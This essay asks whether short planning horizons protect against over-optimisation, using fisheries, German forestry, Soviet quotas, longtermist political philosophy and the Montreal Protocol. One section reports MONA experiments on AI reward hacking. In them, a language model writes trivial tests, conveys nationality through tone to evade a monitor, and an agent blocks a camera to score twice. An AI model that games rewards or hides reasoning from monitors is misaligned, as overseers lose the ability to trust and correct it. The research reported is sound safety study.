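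In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculated a lower bound on how much information a designer would have to specify in advance to make a fixed objective safe for a fully capable agent. The bound is D/p bits, where p is the highest average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any single outcome, and D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes in case the first choices prove unattainable.

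The bound depends heavily on the inputs. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale that runs up to 1, an arbitrary objective yields 0.001, and p is one in a million, the bound is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be no obstacle. The basic theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups, and argue that the difficulty remains. People generalise more flexibly, so the theorem is better evidence about a fixed objective given to an extremely capable machine than about a government.

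*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy objective only has to be accurate among the best options, because that is where optimisation leads. People have some idea what the best options look like for next year's harvest, but not for the year 3000. A complete objective for that year would have to cover goods that nobody has named yet.

Marklund and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, a designer can still gain from an imperfect objective by limiting how capable the agent is. The designer could also keep updating the objective while the agent works, though they leave open when that would be enough. For example, a council that had forgotten about schooling could recover by noticing that children could no longer read and changing its objective. Plans for distant generations could also be corrected, as long as the damage shows while somebody can still repair it.

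## Whether a short horizon prevents over-optimisation

The harm done by over-optimisation supports short-termism only if people with short-term aims are less prone to over-optimise. The theorem about omitted features does not show that they are, because its conditions do not involve time.

How much damage an optimiser can do depends at least on how far ahead it plans, how hard it searches for the best option, and how much of the world it controls. Each of these can change without the others, though it is easy to picture them rising together, as in a world government with a thousand-year plan.

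| | Planning horizon | Search | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monks tending an oak wood | Centuries | Light, since they mostly do what earlier monks did | A few hundred hectares |
| A high-speed trading firm | Under a second | Very hard | Part of one market |
| A fishing fleet with sonar | One season | Hard | Most of a fish stock |
| A wartime government | A few years | Hard | A whole economy |

The monks look furthest ahead and are the least dangerous. The fleet looks no further than autumn and could destroy the stock.

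Shortening an agent's horizon can increase the harm it does before reducing it. A well-meaning ruler who cares about the next thousand years will look after the soil, while one who cares only about the next five may exhaust it. One who cares only about the next five minutes can't organise anything large enough to exhaust it. The horizon at which harm starts to fall depends on how quickly the agent can act. A computer program with access to a power grid might do as much harm in an hour as a fishing fleet does in a season.

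### The case for near aims

The most obvious advantage of a short-term aim is quick feedback. If a mistake grows by 10 per cent a year until somebody checks, it will be 1.1 times its original size after one year and nearly 11 times after 25. People with short-term aims also tend to take smaller steps, so they overshoot by less before they see the harm and turn back.

Some work can also be judged as soon as it is delivered. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman contrast engineers, whose bridge designs and software others can assess on their merits, with leaders of companies and countries, whose strategies nobody can assess with confidence until they have played out. They expect most of the benefit of artificial intelligence to come from systems that do the engineer's kind of work, and they think these systems are safer because they have no long-term goals.

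A short horizon can also discourage people from seeking power, but only if power pays off slowly. Suppose that a private army costs 100 to raise and brings in 5 a year. Raising it pays only for someone who counts more than 20 years of income, so a person with a ten-year horizon would not raise it. But if a coup would bring in 200 by next week, even someone with a very short horizon would find it attractive.

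### Training a machine to be short-sighted

Machine learning researchers can set the planning horizon directly. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. It normally learns to maximise the present reward plus all the rewards it can expect later. A fully myopic agent counts only the present step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a method in between, in which the agent maximises

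immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing how it turns out. This is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, by taking steps that raise the score only in combination.

In one task, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then a poor program that passed them. The short-sighted version had no incentive to write easy tests, because the benefit came a step later. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on good tests that the researchers had held back.

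In another task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model left nationality out of the text but conveyed it through tone. It wrote that a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 had a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English teacher with identical figures had very little to spare. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced this model's performance but not that of the short-sighted model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

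The researchers think the model was disinclined to mention nationality even before training, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide things. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden route.

The remaining task took place on a small grid, where an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to push in only one. The agent could score twice by blocking the camera with a box. This increased the total reward if the second box took fewer than 100 extra steps, but only an agent that looked far enough ahead would discover it. With an accurate overseer, an agent that looked one step ahead behaved as intended, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With a less reliable overseer, the agent needed a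 somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but there was still a range of horizons at which it didn't cheat.

These experiments support the mechanism well but are only weak evidence of how often it matters. The researchers designed all three tasks so that cheating would be rewarded. The language tasks had only two steps and used a fairly small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the programming task, the researchers told the model to write bad code so that training had something to improve.

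The method can also make it harder for an agent to learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that baffled top players and later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained this way would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for future systems whose plans people may be unable to follow. For the systems of their day, they would rather increase monitoring than use it.

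### Who does the looking ahead

In these experiments the agent became short-sighted but the overseer did not. The foresight moved from one to the other.

What the overseer relies on also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the result a frozen copy of the model got by finishing the loan task, the model again passed on nationality through tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on what it leads to. Even expert help can fail. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high score, and so lead the overseer to approve the trick without understanding it.

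Even with a short horizon, the agent gains by making a bad step look good to the overseer. It can also cheat within a single step, such as by writing a program that just lists the answers to the expected tests. And a system can behave as if it were planning even when its training never rewarded planning, just as language models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. This counts against Barak and Edelman's confidence that systems built for short-term goals cannot have long-term ones.

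A society in which everyone acted on near concerns would have the agents but might lack the overseer. Old customs, a constitution or a court might do part of the overseer's job, but the society would then be relying on foresight that somebody exercised earlier. The experiments therefore support a division of labour more than they support short-termism.

### The owner who sells every whale

In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a sole owner of a fishery can do best by wiping out the stock, even without the competition between boats that people often blame for over-fishing.

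Suppose that a whale population grows by at most 5 per cent a year, money earns 10 per cent, the price of whales is constant, and catching them costs almost nothing. Whales worth £1 million today will be worth at most £1.05 million next year. If the owner kills and sells them all now and banks the money, it will grow to £1.1 million. The same is true of any smaller number of whales, so the owner never gains by waiting. Catching only each year's growth would bring in at most £50,000 a year for ever, which has a present value of £50,000/0.10, or £500,000, half of what the owner gets by selling everything now.

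A lower interest rate changes the answer by degrees. In the standard logistic model, a stock of size x grows by gx(1 − x/K) a year, where g is the highest growth rate and K is the most whales that the ocean can support. The owner does best to hold the stock where one more whale would add growth at the same rate that money earns, r:

g(1 − 2x/K) = r, so x = (K/2)(1 − r/g).

If g is 5 per cent, an owner keeps half of the maximum population when the interest rate is zero, 40 per cent when it is 1 per cent, 20 per cent when it is 3 per cent, and none when it is 5 per cent or more.

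This is a serious counterexample to the claim that a short horizon protects things. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a pound due in thirty years is worth less than six pence today. An owner that impatient will sell every whale, even with no competitor forcing the decision and no distant goal to pursue.

But lengthening the horizon would not save the whales by itself. An owner who wanted only to leave as much money as possible to descendants a century from now would still sell them, because money is a proxy that leaves out everything else about whales. At 10 per cent, £1 million from the sale would become about £13.8 billion, while £1 million of whales growing at 5 per cent would be worth at most £132 million. Nobody should count on a century of 10 per cent returns, but any rate reliably above 5 per cent gives the same ranking.

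In such a model, the cost of finding the last whales usually protects them. As whales become scarce, each catch costs more, and the owner stops when the price no longer covers the cost. Technology that makes whales easier to find, such as better sonar, weakens this protection and can lead to the last whales being killed even if nobody's horizon changes.

### Quarterly earnings

Critics of modern companies say that managers harm their own firms by cutting research and maintenance to raise this quarter's profit. The evidence for this is mixed.

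Managers often say that short-term pressure harms their companies. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed about 400 American financial executives, and 78 per cent said they would give up some economic value to report smoother earnings. In 2013 the consultancy McKinsey and a Canadian pension investor surveyed more than 1,000 directors and senior executives. Of these, 63 per cent said that pressure for short-term results had risen over the previous five years, and 86 per cent thought that a longer horizon would improve performance. Executives have an interest in favouring longer horizons, however, because investors find it harder to sack someone whose results are not due for a decade.

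McKinsey later compared companies directly and found that those it classed as long-term had grown faster. The economist Larry Summers was unconvinced, because firms with good prospects can afford to invest for the long term, so success might cause patience rather than result from it. Steven Kaplan, another economist, pointed out that people had been complaining about corporate short-termism since the 1980s. If American companies had been underinvesting for that long, their profits should have suffered by now, and they hadn't. Investors also pay a great deal for young companies that have never made a profit, which suggests they look beyond the next quarter.

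One of McKinsey's five indicators of short-termism was how often a firm beat its target for earnings per share by less than two cents, compared with how often it narrowly missed. A firm that narrowly beats its target through creative accounting has improved its reported earnings without trading future profit for present profit, so some of what McKinsey counted as short-termism wasn't really about time.

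Frequent feedback helps only when it measures what people care about. A quarterly target gives managers forty chances in a decade to learn what pleases investors, and if the target is a poor proxy for that broader aim, they will become good at the wrong thing sooner.

### How far ahead anyone can see

A society would lose little by planning over a short horizon if nobody could see further anyway. Barak and Edelman argue that many real systems are chaotic and become unpredictable after some finite time, beyond which the best forecaster does no better than someone using a rule of thumb. They don't measure this, but they cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of large firms averaged 6.7 and doctors 7.4, as a sign that long-range decisions benefit less from raw intelligence. But boards may just want other qualities in a chief executive.

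In practice, how far ahead people can forecast depends on the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. In a later study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, he and his colleagues found that specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Some things are predictable for much longer, such as the decay of plutonium-239, half of which will remain after about 24,000 years.

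David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss forecasts over much longer periods in *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Direct evidence about such forecasts is scarce, since few people a century ago wrote down predictions precise enough to score. Planning is also harder than forecasting, because a planner needs to know what difference an act will make and whether that difference is good. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's work on the scope of longtermism adds that value is especially hard to predict, since it depends on the number of people, their health, education and lifespan, and much else.

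None of this proves that a planner should ignore the distant future. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney builds two models around the difficulty of predictably affecting it. A simpler calculation than either assumes that an act produces the same benefit every year until an unforeseen event cancels it, and that such an event has a constant chance r of happening each year. The share of the expected benefit that arrives within t years is then about 1 − e<sup>−rt</sup>. If r is 2 per cent, 86 per cent of the benefit arrives in the first century, but if r is 0.01 per cent, only 1 per cent does.

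Someone who cares about people a million years from now but believes the 2 per cent figure should therefore choose much as a fairly patient short-termist would. *Longtermist Myopia*, Amanda Askell and Sven Neth's chapter in the same collection, takes its title from the possibility that a longtermist might have reason to act short-sightedly. This possibility makes the dispute less about whom we should care for and more about how quickly the effects of different acts fade. A new tax law may last a decade. The benefit of preventing an extinction may last much longer, because extinction can't be reversed, although another disaster could still cancel that benefit.

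The philosopher Philip Kitcher's chapter, *Coping with Myopia*, is about how people might benefit the far future although they foresee it poorly. In earlier work, including *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher followed John Dewey in arguing that people make progress by solving the problems they face, not by getting closer to a final goal. On that view, a generation can do its part by fixing what it finds wrong and leaving its successors able to do the same. This fits short-termism well and requires no forecast of the distant future. Its weakness is that people must recognise a problem before they can solve it. Kitcher's remedy is to ensure that those who suffer from a practice get a hearing, which is hard to do for people who are not yet alive.

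### Other ways to hold back

Planners who fear over-optimisation have alternatives to a short horizon. Several of these limit how hard people search for the best plan without limiting how far ahead they look.

One way to avoid over-optimisation is to satisfice, or accept an option that is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in the 1950s. A fishing company that is content with 1,000 tonnes a year will stop there even if it could catch more. But whether it does harm depends on where it sets the target. If the stock grows by 1,200 tonnes a year, the catch is sustainable, but if it grows by only 800, the company will eventually exhaust the stock. Satisficing also doesn't rule out extreme options, since a drastic plan that meets the target counts as good enough.

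Robust satisficing instead means choosing the plan that turns out acceptably in the largest number of possible futures. Suppose a city must choose a water system without knowing how its climate will change, and any result of 2 or more is acceptable.

| | Wetter | Unchanged | Drier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reservoir | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Several small sources | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The small sources pass in every case, so the city can choose them without assigning any probabilities. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether this rule's appeal implicitly depends on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. They also ask why a planner should satisfice at all, rather than look for the best plan and count robustness as one of its merits. The first worry has some force, since a planner who counts futures can change the result by splitting "drier" into five separate cases.

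Jessica Taylor's quantilisation (2015), which Farquhar and colleagues mention among earlier methods for avoiding over-optimisation, puts a numerical limit on expected harm. The planner scores options from a trusted source, such as what careful people ordinarily do, and picks at random from the top fraction q rather than taking the highest-scoring option. No option is more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level.

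Suppose that one of 10,000 ordinary proposals would be disastrous, and that it also scores highest. A maximiser will choose it, whereas a planner who picks at random from the top 1 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the planner's choice averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.9 for the best of 10,000, so caution lowers the expected score but still leaves it well above average. Repetition weakens this protection, because seventy independent choices, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, carry about an even chance of at least one disaster. Imitating ordinary behaviour also offers no protection if that behaviour is itself slowly depleting the sea's fish.

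Keeping decisions reversible helps when people expect to learn something. Suppose a city is considering draining a marsh that nobody could restore afterwards, with a 60 per cent chance of a gain of 60 and a 40 per cent chance of a loss of 70. Draining it now is worth 8 on average. If a year's study would show which outcome to expect, at a cost of 5, waiting is worth 0.6 × 60 − 5, or 31. But if the study would reveal nothing, the city would spend 5 and only delay the decision.

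Diversity protects societies in a different way. Suppose each farming scheme has a one-in-ten chance of ruining whoever adopts it. If ten towns all adopt the same scheme, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them will be ruined. If each picks a different scheme and the risks are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, though it is more likely than not that at least one will. The average loss is the same, but with different schemes some towns nearly always survive, and they can help their neighbours and copy what worked. Diversity makes things worse if one failure ruins everybody. Ten laboratories that each have a 1 per cent chance of releasing a deadly virus are together almost ten times as likely to cause a release as one laboratory.

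### When a short horizon does protect people

A short horizon can protect people if the damage shows while someone can still repair it, and if those who see it have the means and the motive to act. Fishermen may soon complain about a factory whose waste kills fish the same week, but perhaps nobody will complain about a farm that loses a millimetre of soil a year. People also have to be watching the thing they value rather than a poor proxy for it.

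Every actor's ordinary steps must also be too small to cause irreparable harm. That requires a limit on how much any one actor controls, which short-sightedness doesn't provide. Finally, where something valuable grows more slowly than invested money, someone has to give weight to its future, because an owner who wants only the best return will sell it.

The Swiss village of Törbel came close to meeting all these conditions. Neighbours could count each other's cows, one extra cow could not ruin the pasture, and the rule of 1517 restrained households that thought only of the coming summer. The fishing fleet fails most of these conditions, because it can empty the sea before anyone has a bad season as a warning. A catch limit would help, but whoever sets it has to think beyond the current season.

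## Planning a whole society for the distant future

If a government sets a bad catch limit, the fishing fleet will probably complain within a season. A government that organised a whole society around the distant future would decide far more, and might not learn for generations that it was wrong. Critics claim that such a society would lose the ability to notice and correct its mistakes. No state has organised itself around people living thousands of years from now, so the evidence comes from plans that covered decades or a century.

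### Popper's two kinds of engineer

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper described two ways of reforming a society. Utopian engineers first decide what the ideal society would be, then judge every step by whether it leads there. Piecemeal engineers look for the worst evils of the present and fight them one at a time, for example with unemployment insurance. If a piecemeal reform fails, the damage is limited and the next government can undo it.

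Popper thought that utopian engineers would prevent themselves from learning whether their plans were working. Rebuilding a society disrupts many lives for years, so its rulers hear many complaints and have to ignore most of them to get anything built. But they also need those complaints to learn that the plan is failing. Once people are afraid to criticise, even a benevolent dictator can't find out whether a measure has worked as intended.

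He had other objections. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. A plan that outlasts its founders may pass to successors with a different ideal, in which case the first generation made its sacrifices for nothing. And since there is no scientific way to choose between ideals, people who disagree about them are likely to end up using force.

None of this rules out looking far ahead. Popper allowed that a piecemeal reformer might hope for an ideal state one day, and in *The Poverty of Historicism* he counted constitutional reform as piecemeal. He cared more about whether reformers expected surprises and could trace the effects of their reforms.

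Some changes can't be made gradually. Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, because switching town by town would have caused head-on collisions. But a big step is much less worrying when its results come quickly and are easy to interpret, and the Swedish government was changing only one rule and could count the accidents the next day.

### Scientific forestry

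*Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott's collection of cases of failed state planning, begins with German forests. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests would bring in. An old forest was hard to count, since it held trees of many species and ages, and villagers also took fodder, fruit, resin and medicines from it. Foresters drew up tables giving the volume of timber in a standard tree of each size. They then made the forests fit the tables by felling the existing trees and planting a single species, often Norway spruce, in even-aged rows.

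The first planting usually grew very well. Scott attributes this to the soil that the old mixed forest had built up. The second planting often did much worse, and Scott quotes a German forester who put the loss at 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of spruce. Storms and insects also did more damage to rows of identical trees. Foresters eventually put out nesting boxes and ant colonies to replace what the old forest had provided naturally.

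A hypothetical example shows why nobody stopped sooner. Suppose a mixed forest yields 100 units of timber every 80 years, while planted spruce yields 140 at the first felling and then a quarter less each time than the time before.

| Years after planting | Spruce felled | Spruce, running total | Mixed forest, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 140 | 140 | 100 |
| 160 | 105 | 245 | 200 |
| 240 | 79 | 324 | 300 |
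| 320 | 59 | 383 | 400 |

The forester who plants the spruce retires before anyone fells it, and the first felling looks very successful. Spruce doesn't yield less than the mixed forest until the third felling, and its cumulative yield doesn't fall behind until the fourth.

This is a better test of long-term planning than most, because the foresters were planning a century ahead. The Saxon mining official Hans Carl von Carlowitz had argued in 1713 that people should fell trees no faster than they grow back, and German foresters made that their guiding principle. They still managed the forests by a proxy, timber volume, which left out the soil. But short-termists can't claim that they would have done better, because with these figures anyone who discounts the future by even 1 per cent a year would plant the spruce.

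Scott's account also simplifies the history. Villagers had already depleted the soil in many of these forests by grazing animals and raking up fallen leaves, so spruce was not the only cause. Hans Pretzsch and colleagues reported in 2014 that spruce stands in Central Europe were growing faster than comparable stands had in 1960, probably helped by a warmer climate. The case against single-species planting now rests more on the fragility of such forests. Since 2018, drought and bark beetles have killed trees, mostly spruce, across several hundred thousand hectares of Germany.

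Scott thought the worst planning disasters combined four things: a simplified official picture of society, great confidence in redesigning it scientifically, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. He did not include a distant goal among them. One of his examples is Tanzania, where in the 1970s the government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from their fields.

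He chose his cases because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often large plans fail. The World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox was as ambitious as anything in his book. It began by trying to vaccinate nearly everyone. Then a team in Nigeria that was short of vaccine tried vaccinating only the people around each known case, and the outbreaks stopped. The campaign adopted the method elsewhere, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Its managers had one fixed goal, but they could count cases every week and were willing to change how they worked.

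### Soviet production quotas

Soviet leaders asked people to accept hardship for the sake of a communist future, but factory managers' daily work was governed by yearly, quarterly and monthly quotas. The economist Eugène Zaleski found that the five-year plans were closer to visions of growth than to working instructions. These short-term targets complicate the obvious reading of the Soviet economy as a warning to longtermists.

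Those quotas distorted what the factories made. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories were producing the heaviest chandeliers possible because the state measured their output in tonnes. Changing the measure didn't solve the problem. The economic historian Alec Nove explained in a 1958 article on Soviet "success indicators" that targets set by value encouraged factories to use expensive materials.

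Managers also hid what their factories could do. Joseph Berliner's *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), which drew on interviews with former Soviet managers and engineers, described how planners raised the target after a good year. Suppose a factory can make 120 units and has a target of 100. The manager gets a bonus of 10 for meeting the target and 0.2 for each extra unit, and next year's target will be 3 per cent above this year's output. A manager who makes 120 earns a bonus of 14, but gets none the next year because the target is then about 124. One who only meets each target earns 10 a year for seven years before the target passes 120, and the planners learn very little about what the factory could produce.

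Stalin punished people for bad news. In 1934 he publicly claimed that the Soviet population was 168 million, but the 1937 census counted about 162 million, after millions had died in the famine of 1932–33. He suppressed the census and had several of the statisticians responsible arrested and shot. From 1933 officials also estimated harvests from the crop standing in the fields, so their figures included grain that farms later lost while reaping and carting it.

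Soviet newspapers mocked absurd quotas, and in 1965 the government replaced gross output with sales and profit as its main targets. Correction still failed, largely because customers couldn't take their business elsewhere and voters couldn't remove the government. Over-optimisation usually brings gains at first and trouble later, and the quotas did achieve some of what their designers wanted. The economic historian Robert Allen argues in *Farm to Factory* (2003) that output targets helped to industrialise the country quickly by drawing underused rural labour into factories, and that growth faltered decades later.

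### A longtermist state and its citizens

The most direct study of a society organised around the far future is *What Would a Longtermist Society Look Like?*, a chapter by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar in *Essays on Longtermism*. They define a longtermist perspective as one that assesses acts almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future. In a partially longtermist society, the state and its citizens give this perspective some weight and spend perhaps 2 to 10 per cent of their resources on the far future. A strictly longtermist state would judge everything from this perspective and might spend 10 to 85 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar find it implausible that a state and all its citizens would be strictly longtermist, and they worry more about a strictly longtermist state that rules over people who don't share its views.

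"Short-termism as a defence against over-optimisation" predicts that even a strict state would look after the living, because unhappy or unhealthy people do worse work and people who are badly treated may bring down the government. The state would therefore want its citizens to have good food, housing, healthcare, education, entertainment and therapy, much as a company that cares only about profit may still give its staff pleasant offices.

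This reasoning gives the state grounds to protect people only while they are useful or dangerous. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar concede that a longtermist state might decline to fund palliative care or a long retirement. People who are dying will do no more research, and very old pensioners are unlikely to revolt. Younger workers might object because they expect to grow old themselves, but that gives the state a reason to provide only enough care to keep those workers content. It could save more money by promising care and not delivering it.

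In 2025, commenting on the forum essay *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, Hadshar wrote that she had become more worried about artificial intelligence making people unnecessary as workers, and no longer felt confident that a strict longtermist state would have practical reasons to look after them. She added that the chapter wasn't meant to endorse valuing people this way, only to show what would follow from it.

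### The argument that planners will drift

Van Hoek, who wrote that essay, thinks Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar worry too little about what officials would do. Officials would be relying on proxy measures to serve people who do not exist yet and can't complain. Van Hoek therefore expects the state to promote those who believe in its current priorities and sideline the sceptics. Small restrictions on dissent would make larger ones seem normal. As talented people left, the state would make leaving harder, and whoever defined success would gain more and more power.

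The mechanism is plausible and adds to Popper's argument. Popper expected rulers to silence the people whom a plan was hurting. Here the plan's beneficiaries are silent from the start, so officials could fail them completely without suppressing anyone. But the essay is inconsistent about how strong the tendency is, first describing a pull that institutions can resist and later calling the loss of adaptive capacity a necessary consequence. Van Hoek supports the claim mainly with an unsourced account of Soviet planning. In it, Van Hoek says that planners couldn't check their goals for decades, though most of the quotas that distorted Soviet industry came due within a year.

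Van Hoek also claims that the far future is only the continuation of today's maintenance, so there is no separate future to serve. This doesn't show that maintenance is enough, because engineers could keep the power and water running perfectly in a city that was slowly using up its only aquifer. According to a note under the essay, van Hoek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT-5 as thinking partners and writing tools, and the ideas came from the author's own work on modelling infectious diseases. The use of AI doesn't affect whether the argument is sound, but readers may want to check the historical claims more carefully.

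The proposed safeguards are more useful than the philosophy. Projects should produce evidence within years or decades, and governments should fund several approaches at once and pay critics out of the budgets they criticise. Governments should also keep it easy to leave and review commitments on fixed dates. Large commitments should need approval from several bodies with conflicting interests. In the comments, Cotton-Barratt basically agreed that a strict longtermist society would need something like this to stay healthy. He said the chapter might have been compatible with the dangers van Hoek describes, but wished it had discussed them more.

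### The defence from institutions

Longtermists have an answer that doesn't involve a strict state. In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt (2022) defend "institutional longtermism", the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority when people build or shape institutions. In a later version, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) ask only that people give very long-term effects significant weight when they evaluate institutions, which leaves plenty of room for other things to matter.

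Barrett and Schmidt distinguish targeted reforms, such as an agency to prevent engineered pandemics, from broad ones that improve a society's general ability to cope. One broad strategy is to make institutions better at improving themselves, by letting them experiment and learn, instead of aiming for an ideal society. Popper would probably have had little objection to this. They also argue that if we are unsure which values are right, we should prefer free societies, because these are less likely to lock in mistaken values for centuries.

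It is harder to show that longtermist policies are legitimate. Depending on the theory, a state may rule only if the governed consent, if it can justify its laws to all reasonable citizens, or if it acts on the result of a fair democratic procedure. Most citizens have not asked for longtermist policies. Barrett and Schmidt reply that some of these policies may meet the conditions anyway, since a risk to humanity's existence also threatens people now alive. They also discuss the suggestion, made by Ross Mittiga about climate change, that a grave enough threat gives a government emergency powers it would not normally have. They are wary of it because the emergency would last as long as the threat, which could be centuries.

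An argument could take officials from modest longtermism to the strict kind without any drift. Barrett and Schmidt describe the stakes-sensitivity argument, which has two premises: very high stakes outweigh considerations such as justice and legitimacy, and choices that affect the long-term future have very high stakes. The conclusion is that the expected good of the outcome should largely settle those choices. An official who accepted both premises could reason step by step into overriding the voters. Barrett and Schmidt don't rest their case on this argument, and they list as a question for further research the danger that longtermism becomes an ideology that excuses abuses.

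The evidence on democracy is mildly encouraging. Authoritarian governments have poor environmental records so far, although some writers have recommended more authoritarian government for the sake of the climate because elections push politicians to focus on the next few years. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, in which the writer Roman Krznaric found a strong positive correlation with democracy. Rich countries tend to be democratic and can also afford to invest, so this is weak evidence that democracy is the cause. Barrett and Schmidt also suggest that if nobody is very good at predicting the far future, experts have less of an advantage over a diverse public.

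Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, go further and argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions even for a far future of space settlement and advanced artificial intelligence. They ask which institutions help societies find good outcomes, without specifying what those outcomes are. They argue that Marx was right that industrial capitalism pushed down wages and concentrated wealth, but that he failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond, with a welfare state and jobs nobody in his day could have imagined.

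The comparison with Marx supports leaving room for correction, but it is only one case, and several generations of factory workers lived and died before the welfare state arrived. Goldstein and Salib accept that markets underinvest in benefits that arrive after today's buyers and sellers are dead, and that democracies may need radical updating, for instance if artificial voters become easy to copy. So even their defence of ordinary institutions requires somebody to look ahead and redesign them.

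### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known agreement with benefits spread over a century. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, before researchers had settled what caused the hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, agreeing to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, with ten extra years for developing countries.

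Those cuts were too small to stop chlorine rising in the upper atmosphere. But the negotiators had allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. The treaty requires expert assessments at least every four years. If consensus fails, a qualified majority can tighten the limits on substances already covered, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch to alternatives.

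They kept finding mistakes. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The original target covered ozone and left out the climate, another example of the problem of the omitted feature. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 now phases these gases down. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

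The 2022 scientific assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. It projects that, if present policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, by which time most of the people who signed the treaty will have died.

They saw some rewards well before 2066. Makers of substitutes had something to sell, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards more cheaply without CFCs. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about two million cases of skin cancer a year. Because CFCs also trap heat, the treaty will avoid 0.5 to 1 degree of warming by the middle of this century, according to the 2022 assessment.

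The treaty's members also use a proxy, the concentration of chlorine and bromine in the air. Chemists understand very well how these destroy ozone and can measure them all over the world, and nobody can lower the measured concentration through paperwork alone. That makes it a far better target than the weight of chandeliers produced. The case therefore counts against the claim that people can't pursue a distant goal without losing track of it, though it is less reassuring about goals that lack such a measure.

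### Laws for future generations

Wales has tried a more general approach. Its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies such as councils and health boards to set objectives towards seven national goals and take the long term into account. An independent commissioner reviews their work and makes recommendations. The bodies must publish a response, but the commissioner can't overrule them.

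Supporters often point to the Welsh government's 2019 decision to cancel a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over a billion pounds. The commissioner had opposed the road, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, said he would have refused it on cost alone, so it is hard to know how much the Act contributed.

Official evaluations have been lukewarm. The Auditor General for Wales reported in 2020 that public bodies were changing how they worked but needed to do much more. In 2021 a parliamentary committee blamed slow progress partly on short funding cycles, since a health board that learns its budget a year at a time can't easily plan thirty years ahead. In 2025 the Auditor General concluded that the Act was not driving the system-wide change intended. The courts have also been little help to campaigners. When some tried to use the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court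 judge refused the challenge and described the Act as deliberately vague and aspirational.

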